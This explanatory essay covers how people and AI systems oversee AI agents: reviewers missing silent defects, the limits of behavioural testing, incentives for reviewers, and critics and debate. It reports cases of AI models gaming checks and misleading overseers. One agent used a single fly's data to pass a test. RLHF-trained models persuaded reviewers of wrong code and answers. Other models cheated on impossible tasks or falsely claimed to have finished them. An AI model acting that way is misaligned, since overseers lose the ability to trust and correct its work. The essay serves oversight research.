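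In one way, this research is closer to the review of finished work than Bainbridge's half-hour limit is. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that older vigilance studies used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a scan stays in view until the person moves on. An agent's code also stays in view. But someone reviewing an agent's work often has to figure out what an error would look like before searching for it, while a baggage screener already knows what a gun looks like, so the fourfold increase may not carry over to code review.

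If rarity has even a modest effect on reviewers, the 39% in the programming experiment may be too optimistic for everyday work. Two thirds of the tasks in that experiment had a defect of some kind. A reviewer whose agent makes a silent error in one task in 50 has far less reason to expect an error.

Attempts to make people search more carefully have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of a picture they haven't looked at.

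Adding more targets works better. Becker and colleagues asked students to search for a letter T among Ls in pictures, only 10% of which contained a T. In one version, they mixed in 50 extra pictures that all had a T, and pointed out the T after each answer. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, and false alarms remained rare. An earlier version of this method, which presented the extra targets in bursts, increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

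Airport security software sometimes adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was fake once they spot it. A company could similarly plant known defects in its agents' work, though this would take some of reviewers' time. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers straight away which defects were planted might avoid that.

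The bigger problem is that the benefit depends on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, how much they improved at finding each letter depended on how often it was planted. Reviewers who keep finding planted refund bugs may therefore get better at finding refund bugs, but no better at noticing that an agent has built the wrong feature.

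### Missing work

Some errors are hard to spot because they consist of something missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and short description of a social situation, along with an AI model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

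| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| Important step missing | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Even the 39.4% overstates how many people noticed the missing step, because 15.5% reported an error when there was none. Removing a step raised the share of people who objected by about 24 percentage points over that baseline, and adding a contradiction raised it by more than 53. Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but to notice an omission they have to think of what is missing. Omissions were also the hardest errors for AI models to detect when given the same task.

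People also found fewer mistakes when the model's wording was confident. Across all the examples, 40.5% of people reported an error when the wording was confident, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral. The confident wording did not increase people's agreement with the conclusion or their trust in the system.

These people were judging moral reasoning, not an agent's work. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that some may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state, in which case they didn't overlook an error. Still, anyone checking an agent's work has the same difficulty noticing what is missing, such as a security protection the agent left out of code that otherwise works.

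Omissions are a particular problem when an agent does a narrower task than the one it was given. Suppose a company asks an agent to go through 200 contracts and list those that let the supplier raise its prices. The agent searches the 120 contracts with searchable text, skips the 80 that are scanned images, and returns a list of nine contracts with page numbers. A reviewer looks up all nine and finds them correct, but nothing on the list suggests that any contracts are missing.

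To catch this, the reviewer has to start from the request, not the result, and ask how many contracts there were and which ones the agent opened. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did something similar. The brief required the code to ignore capitalization, so that "HIIT" and "hiit" would count as the same type of class. The programmer noticed that the brief's example didn't test this, tried it, and found that the code failed.

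### Expertise and feedback

Programming skill helped people find the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and even advanced programmers only 57.1%. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience delegating work to AI agents made no detectable difference.

Mitchell and colleagues note that even experts rely too heavily on AI when they are slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. People probably find agents most useful in these situations.

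Feedback also seems to help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their first three solutions had turned out, the share of silent defects the programmers fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They went beyond the required checks in about 91% of tasks both before and after the feedback, but they recognised the defect in 54.3% of the later tasks, up from 30.6%. One programmer, who had been sure that all three solutions were right, started looking for traps after learning that one was wrong.

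The researchers gave this feedback to everyone, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The programmers' average confidence on tasks with a silent defect barely changed, from 4.17 before the feedback to 4.09 after it. Reviewers rarely get such feedback in ordinary work, because they may never learn that they missed a silent failure.

### Supervising agents in a laboratory

Experiments with planted defects show how often people miss errors, but they show less about the daily work of supervising an agent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks in a scientifically acceptable way. The report distinguishes between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring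 it as it happens and steering the agent beforehand.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those speeds across the group. Instead, it used the data from a single fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the range that the test accepted.

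The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they audited the agent's procedure. Checking the answer more carefully would not have revealed it, because the answer was about right. The same method would have produced a wrong answer for a less typical fly.

But auditing every procedure would be slow. Passi and Singh cite a case in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, and the log was 7,230 words long.

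People can monitor agents more quickly if they know what to look for. In another task, an agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The lead researcher's simple check for this kind of analysis was to plot the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong.

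But the plot can look fine when the labels are wrong. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language that scientists use, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong frame of the video. The code runs without an error, and each label is off by a fraction of a second.

When steering an agent, the scientists have to decide how much to tell it. If the prompt is short, the agent has to choose its own method and may choose a bad one. Writing a long prompt means the scientists do much of the thinking themselves, which defeats some of the purpose of delegating. A long prompt also makes a test less informative, because the agent may succeed just by following instructions that already contain the solution.

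Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the agent, can see what it is doing and have enough control over it. They argue that companies too often add a pause button or an approval prompt and neglect the rest. They want developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it, and employers to give supervisors the time, training and authority to stop an agent. These recommendations are sensible, but Passi and Singh did not test them. Their fieldwork shows how errors get past careful scientists but does not measure how often.

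### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but it does not apply yet. High-risk systems include certain ones used in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, so an agent that builds a meme site would not normally qualify.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU product-safety laws. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, calls the delay the most consequential of the amendments. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities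 must comply by 2 August 2030.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

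Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. The programming experiment suggests that such a warning is weak protection. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the automatic checks covered only the basics, and the participants still failed to fix 61% of the silent defects.

The law requires effective oversight but does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. This requirement could support a stricter reading, in which a provider has to show that its overseers can find realistic faults. The provider could do this by planting faults and counting how many the overseers catch. The planted faults would have to include well-done work that answers the wrong request, because an overseer looking for anomalies may see nothing unusual in it.

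## Why does checking outputs work less well as agents do more?

A company can plant faults to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch today, but that share may fall as its agents take on more work. The results that people review may not show what goal an agent is pursuing, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any review the company can afford. Training can remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Keeping people looking for errors also costs more as the errors become rarer.

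### Outputs do not identify goals

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and reviewers approve its first 500 decisions. The shop wants the agent to refund customers who are owed money, but the agent may have learned to refund anyone who asks. If the customers who asked in those 500 cases were exactly the ones owed money, both goals lead to the same decisions.

To put this formally, let *A* and *B* be the two goals and let *D* be the record that the reviewers see. If an agent with goal *A* and an agent with goal *B* would act identically in every reviewed case, then

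P(*D* | *A*) = P(*D* | *B*).

By Bayes' rule, the odds of one goal against the other after the review are

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] = P(*A*) / P(*B*).

These are the same odds as before the review. Reviewers who started out thinking the intended goal was four times as likely as the other should still think so after 500 approvals, or after 500,000 of the same kind. The record rules out goals such as refunding nobody, but it doesn't help reviewers tell which of these two goals the agent has.

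*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that can pick up clues about whether someone is testing them. In one example, three agents cross a bridge over lava, and the bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts. The first agent avoids lava wherever it is. The second steers by the guardrails and would fall in without them. The third's goal is to take as few steps as possible, and it keeps to the safe path only where there are plenty of guardrails. All three cross safely in every test, but half the layouts in real use have no guardrails.

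No test can rule out every other explanation. A driving examiner can't tell whether a learner drives carefully only during the test, but driving tests are still useful, partly because examiners know a lot about what people want, including that learners want to stay alive. People know much less about what goals an agent has learned, and training can leave it with a substitute goal that nobody thought of, such as reaching the wall in CoinRun.

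Tests can still expose failures and show how an agent behaves under the conditions tested, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim otherwise. The shop would learn more from a single refund request by a customer who isn't owed one than from another 500,000 ordinary cases. Moving the coin in CoinRun was the same kind of test. But somebody has to think of the wrong goal before they can design a case that exposes it.

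The same paper also shows that the less an agent's observations reveal about whether it is being tested or used, the less its behaviour can differ between the two. If they reveal nothing, the agent must behave the same way on average in both, whatever its goal. A shop that reviews a random sample of real refunds therefore avoids much of the problem, as long as its customers keep making the same kinds of request.

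### Rare failures need many checks

Even a perfectly representative sample may be too small to contain a rare failure. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a reviewer needs enough tasks to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

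To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a reviewer has to check about 30,000 tasks without finding a failure. That total is 10,000 times the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If the reviewer finds one failure, they have to check about 47,000 tasks in total without finding a second.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If reviewers catch only a fraction *d* of failures, they see failures at a rate of *dp*, so they need to check 3 / (*dp*) tasks. In the programming experiment with planted defects, reviewers fixed 39% of the silent ones. The lowest rate for any single defect was 8%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system that rates teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors.

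| Share of failures caught | Clean reviews needed to rule out 1 in 100 | Clean reviews needed to rule out 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 40% | 750 | 75,000 |
| 8% | 3,750 | 375,000 |

At ten minutes each, 75,000 reviews would take one person about seven years of full-time work. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10% of the correct outputs, and at that rate reviewers would raise about 7,500 false alarms. If the agent failed once in 10,000 tasks, the 75,000 tasks would include seven or eight real failures, and the reviewers would catch about three of them.

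The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent and representative of the agent's future work. If 30,000 refund requests all come from one shop's summer sale, they may provide little evidence about how the agent will handle its winter returns. An agent that misreads a certain phrase the same way every time will also fail in clusters, so thousands of requests without that phrase provide no evidence about the misreading. And if reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of failure, *d* is zero and no number of reviews is enough.

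Most work doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near 1 in 10,000. A company that can accept one broken web page in 100 needs only 750 reviews. But the rate a company can accept usually falls as its agents do more work. Suppose it can tolerate ten serious failures a year. If its agents do 10,000 tasks a year, the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, which takes 7,500 trial tasks to establish if reviewers catch 40% of failures. If they do a million tasks, the acceptable rate is 1 in 100,000, which takes 750,000 trial tasks. In both cases the trial has to be three quarters as large as a year's work. If the company can tolerate only one failure a year, the trial has to be seven and a half times as large as a year's work.

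As well as running random trials, engineers who face this problem in other fields test the conditions most likely to cause a failure and use what they know about how the system works. Both methods can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but they require some idea of what might go wrong. A bridge designer knows that heavy lorries and high winds are dangerous, but it is harder to predict which innocent-looking request an agent will misunderstand.

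### Training that leaves the subtle errors

Developers use reviewers' objections to improve the agent, so the errors that remain are harder for reviewers to catch. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a batch of work. Ninety are noticeable, and reviewers catch 90% of those. Ten are subtle, and reviewers catch 10% of those. They catch 81 noticeable errors and one subtle one, or 82% of the total. If the developer trains the agent not to repeat any error that reviewers caught, the next batch contains nine errors of each kind. The same reviewers, working just as hard, now catch only half of the errors.

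| Batch | Noticeable errors | Subtle errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 82% | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% | 7.4 |

The best reason not to worry is in the last column, which shows that reviewers miss fewer errors each time even as their catch rate falls sharply. If training only removed errors, that drop would be a sign of progress.

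But training doesn't always remove an error. It rewards whatever reviewers approve of, and an agent can win their approval by making the same mistake less noticeable. If 20 of the 82 errors that reviewers caught in the first batch came back as subtle ones, the second batch would contain nine noticeable errors and 29 subtle ones. Reviewers would miss 27 of them, up from 18 in the first batch. In this example, reviewers miss more errors than before if more than about one in eight of the caught errors become subtle.

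In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of selection to affect AI systems that do research. They argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's mistakes where people are least likely to catch them, and that the mistakes may become harder to spot over time.

The best-known experiment on this question is now dated, as it used two small models from 2023. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Collecting a human rating for every answer would be too expensive, so developers usually use a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings.

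For the programming part, Wen and colleagues watched how people check code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. Then they gave ten students with Python experience programs that the model had written before and after this training. The students had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct.

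After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, though hardly any more of them were correct. The students' judgements were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%, and they accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra errors weren't due to laziness. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote.

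In the other part of the experiment, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. Wen and colleagues trained the model using two different reward models. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after training with one, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the other. The model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments.

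In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with this part. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding right, which left the model being trained with little to learn except how to be persuasive.

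Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models, using the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found cut-off text in about a third of the programming problems but did not rerun that part. They said they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of the effect there.

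In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team said that cutting off text is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage because real reviewers don't have time to check long documents. The second reason is somewhat convincing, since people do approve summaries of reports they haven't read. But the original paper presented its setup as ordinary practice and did not mention either choice. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a model learns to persuade when nobody can check its answers, but poor evidence that standard training usually has this effect. The programming result is stronger because the reward resembled what the students did.

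Later studies suggest the same, though they also used small models. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers who couldn't see the products' specifications. When the customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K screens, when none did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that similar training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%, and also produced more half-truths, weasel words and unverified claims in a shopping test.

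Liang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They showed the simulated customer what would probably happen after the purchase before asking for a rating. The customer could no longer give a good rating before discovering that the television lacked 8K, and chatbots trained on these ratings became more truthful and more useful. A study with real users also favoured the method. The method requires predicting the outcome, which is easier for a television purchase than for a five-year business plan.

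Evidence about larger models is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. We would expect these results if training had rewarded looking successful, but they don't show that the models' errors are getting harder to notice. These errors are easy to catch because the testers know the tasks are impossible.

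### Paying people to stay alert

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that motivating people to check an AI system costs more as the system becomes more accurate. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox (Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

A simple example shows why. Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer $2 worth of effort per task and always finds the error if there is one. The company can't see how carefully the reviewer looks, so it pays a bonus whenever the final result is correct. The reviewer's effort makes a difference only when the agent has made an error, which happens with probability *p*. Checking therefore raises the reviewer's expected pay by *p* times the bonus, and is worth the effort only if

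bonus > $2 / *p*.

| Agent's error rate | Bonus needed per correct result |
|---|---|
| 10% | $20 |
| 1% | $200 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 |

The company has to pay this bonus on nearly every task, because nearly every result is correct. Suppose an error costs it $100,000 and the error rate is 0.1%. Careful checking would take $2 of effort per task and save $100 on average, but the company would have to pay $2,000 to get that checking, so it will sensibly leave the work unchecked. The same applies to any error that costs between $2,000 and $2 million.

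*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that better-designed bonuses don't solve the problem. If payment depends only on whether results are correct, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer, though it may grow much more slowly than in the example. The proof covers payment schemes that use spot checks or bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers.

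In the model, reviewers care only about money and effort, and their pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. Real reviewers have reasons other than a bonus to do their job properly, such as professional pride and the fear of being sacked or sued. The result is therefore best read as describing the pressure on reviewers, some of whom will resist it.

Some evidence suggests that real people respond to this pressure. In a field experiment run by Dell'Acqua and described by Harvard D3, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés, some with help from an AI system. Those who had help knew whether the system was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. On average, recruiters with a less accurate system were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's paper on the experiment, concludes that employers may have to trade off the quality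 of the AI against the effort people make.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers for finding them. In the example, the company could put a deliberate error into 5% of tasks and pay slightly more than $40 for each one found. Checking would then be worth just over $2 per task to the reviewer, however rarely the agent made errors of its own. This would cost the company about $2 per task instead of $2,000.

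Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if they can't tell those errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that people have already corrected in the AI system's work, because those are certain to be realistic. But people noticed all of these mistakes, so they will include few of the subtle errors that remain after training.

### Reviewers' hours

Even well-motivated reviewers have only so much time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

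*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* is the time each one takes to review properly and *C* is the reviewers' total time. Suppose agents produce 600 items a week and each takes ten minutes to review. That is 100 hours of work, enough for three people. If the agents double their output, the same three people can leave half of it unreviewed or spend five minutes on each item.

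Patent offices provide evidence that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. According to research that Naito cites, examiners who get less time per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, including more invalid ones.

If the amount of work grows by a fixed percentage each year, hiring more reviewers only delays the point at which they fall behind. At 30% annual growth, each doubling of the number of reviewers delays that point by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Slowing the growth is more effective, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time before reviewers fall behind. Naito has not calibrated this model against real institutions, and the 30% is only an illustration.

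The argument is strongest for institutions such as courts and scientific journals, which can't control how much people send them. A company can limit its agents' work to what its reviewers can check, though it may lose money by doing so. Faster review would also help. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon suggests that anything that makes inspection quicker or easier will improve results. A single improvement, like hiring, helps only until the work outgrows it, but tools that kept improving as fast as the work grew would solve the shortage of reviewers' time.

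### Is checking easier than doing?

Checking work usually takes far less effort than producing it. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 1,022,117 takes a long time by hand, but anyone can check in a minute that 1,009 × 1,013 is the right answer. If all work were like this, people could supervise agents much more capable than themselves.

Some important work can be checked without reading all of it. A proof checker is a program that goes through a formal mathematical proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. It applies the same rules to every step, however long the proof is or however persuasive the argument seems. A mathematician can therefore accept a proof thousands of lines long without reading it. They still have to read the statement of the theorem, because an agent may have proved something slightly different from what they asked for, but the statement is usually much shorter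 than the proof.

Code with thorough tests has some of the same advantages. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual rather than apparent correctness. Those models produced more correct work and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Selection helps when the check measures what people want, because the check then catches errors. But even a full set of tests doesn't help if whoever wrote it misunderstood the request, as with the tests for scrolling on the meme page.

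Even when checking work is easier than doing it, checking may still take too long. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check work that would take them two hours to do, they can keep up with agents that do the work of 12 people. If the agents do the work of 100 people, the reviewer can check only part of it.

Checking a claim that something is absent can also be as hard as doing the original work. If an agent finds a clause that lets a supplier raise its prices, a lawyer can confirm this by reading the clause. If the agent reports that no other contract contains such a clause, the lawyer can confirm it only by searching all the other contracts, which is the job they gave the agent. The same problem arises with claims like "there are no security holes" and "nothing else in the accounts looks suspicious".

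Other tasks have no reliable check, however much effort goes into checking. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it one. Deciding what a body of research implies is hard to check, because a whole field can misjudge it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. A reviewer from that period would have approved a paper that made the same mistake.

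Many jobs combine work that is easy to check with work that is hard to check. An agent that writes a market report may do arithmetic that a spreadsheet can check, quote sources that a reviewer can look up, and recommend a strategy that nobody can evaluate for years. A reviewer who confirms the arithmetic and quotations may think they have checked the report, even though its value depends mostly on the recommendation.

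### Sampling and later correction

A company can learn how often its agents fail by reviewing a random sample of their tasks, which is representative of the work so far. The number of reviews needed to rule out a given failure rate doesn't depend on the total amount of work. If reviewers catch 40% of failures, 750 clean reviews are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, whether the agents completed 10,000 tasks or 10 million.

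Sampling measures failures but does little to stop them. A company that reviews 5% of its agents' work and catches 40% of the failures in that sample will catch only 2% of all failures. This is fine for broken web pages that someone can repair later, but payments that nobody can reverse need a check before they happen.

Reviewing fewer tasks also lets people review each one more carefully. Suppose a company has 1,000 hours for reviews, and that 1% of tasks contain an ordinary error and another 1% contain a subtle one. It could do 6,000 ten-minute reviews that catch 40% of the ordinary errors and 5% of the subtle ones, or 1,000 hour-long reviews that catch 90% of the ordinary errors and 60% of the subtle ones.

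| | Ordinary errors found | Subtle errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 quick reviews | 24 | 3 |
| 1,000 thorough reviews | 9 | 6 |

The quick reviews find more errors in total, but the thorough reviews are the better choice if training has already removed most of the ordinary errors.

Companies can also concentrate human review on the riskiest work. One suggestion in the Wharton article on human review is to automate decisions where the AI system is highly confident and have people look at the harder ones. This makes sense if the system is usually right when it is confident, but it would miss an agent that has misunderstood a request without realising it, because such an agent has no reason to be unsure. It is therefore still worth reviewing some confident decisions at random.

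People later find and fix many of the errors that reviewers miss, for example when a customer complains or an accountant notices that the figures don't add up. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has progressed in much the same way, despite many bad judgements by individual scientists. Later experiments exposed the mistakes, as they eventually did with belief in the aether. This works well in physics, where researchers can easily test most ideas, but less well in psychology, where they often can't.

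People can correct an agent after it makes an error only if the error has a visible effect and someone traces that effect back to the agent's work. Delay matters too, because an agent may repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices it. The harm also has to be small enough to survive. If a shop finds from its annual accounts that its agent has been refunding everyone who asks, it has lost some money and can retrain the agent. But if agents contribute to a mistaken judgement that a new AI system is safe to release, the first visible effect may be a disaster.

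## Can other AI systems do the checking?

People can't review everything that agents do, but other AI systems might be able to. An AI reviewer can read every file and every log line at a much lower cost than a person. Its verdict may also be wrong, so most proposals leave the final judgement to a person and try to make that judgement easier. Someone who would miss a flaw in 5,000 lines of code may be able to confirm it once an AI system points to the line.

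### Critics

The simplest arrangement is a critic, a model that looks for flaws in another model's work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to do this for short summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). One model answers a question about a passage. The critic, which can be the same model, is given the passage, question and answer, and describes a flaw in the answer. A person then decides whether the flaw is real. For example, one answer described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. Anyone can confirm this omission by checking the passage.

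People who had the critic's help found about 50% more flaws. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. However, models could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code. They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a critic by rewarding criticisms that people rated highly. The critic caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

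The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms. Their filtering still takes time, and the reviewer must be able to tell real bugs from invented ones.

### Debate

A second AI system could challenge the critic when it is wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems to argue against each other. Both receive a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

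"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller may have forgotten about the passport, but can easily judge the argument once somebody mentions it. The debaters don't have to list everything relevant to the choice, because each raises only the point most likely to change the traveller's mind.

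The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In mathematics, this can let a judge settle questions far beyond their own abilities. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them. But the debater must also say how many there are in each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too. The opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the debater splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

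More formally, let *H* be a judge who can do only quick calculations, *q* the question and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on the debaters' statements. The first debater can win if

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1.

The first debater can win if it has an opening statement that lets it answer every possible reply, round after round, and lead the judge to accept. With a single statement and no opponent, this method covers the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, it covers PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger.

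Debate could also help with claims that something is absent. If an agent reports that only nine of 200 contracts allow price rises, an opponent that finds a tenth can point to it, and a lawyer can check that one clause instead of searching every contract. But if the tenth contract is a scanned image and both the agent and its opponent skipped the scans, the lawyer won't hear about it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory of debate let the honest side do an impractically large amount of computation. They designed versions in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount, even against an opponent with far more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another difficulty, in which a debater can defend a wrong answer with an argument so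 long and complicated that the honest side has no short reply.

### Splitting up the task

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from the idea that a person may be able to manage a task they couldn't do or judge as a whole. Suppose someone wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page engineering design. They break this into smaller questions, such as what happens if a certain pump fails. Copies of an AI system answer these questions, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to produce the combined answer directly, so it can help with harder questions in the next round.

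In this scheme, known as iterated amplification, the person conveys their goal through the questions they ask and how they weigh the answers. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems into parts, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks.

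Checking the parts also doesn't guarantee that the whole serves its purpose. In one of the security failures described earlier, a reviewing agent approved unsafe code because it matched a faulty plan. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently advanced system might eventually choose the smaller questions too. A misunderstanding at that stage could pass through every later check.

### Judges who know less

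To test such methods, researchers need tasks whose answers they know but which the judge can't do alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) proposed using tasks at which specialists succeed but ordinary people and the AI system fail. The ordinary people try to get good answers from the system, and the specialists judge whether they succeeded. In a first experiment, people consulted an unreliable chatbot while answering exam questions and questions about passages they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it.

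The newest experiment with human judges gives debate some support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. One topic was supersonic aircraft, which some people believe never existed. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side spoke three times, and chose again.

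Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When a single system argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy did not improve. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Despite these improvements, an individual judge who had read a debate was still wrong about two times in five, compared with one in two for a coin toss.

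Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model produced mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

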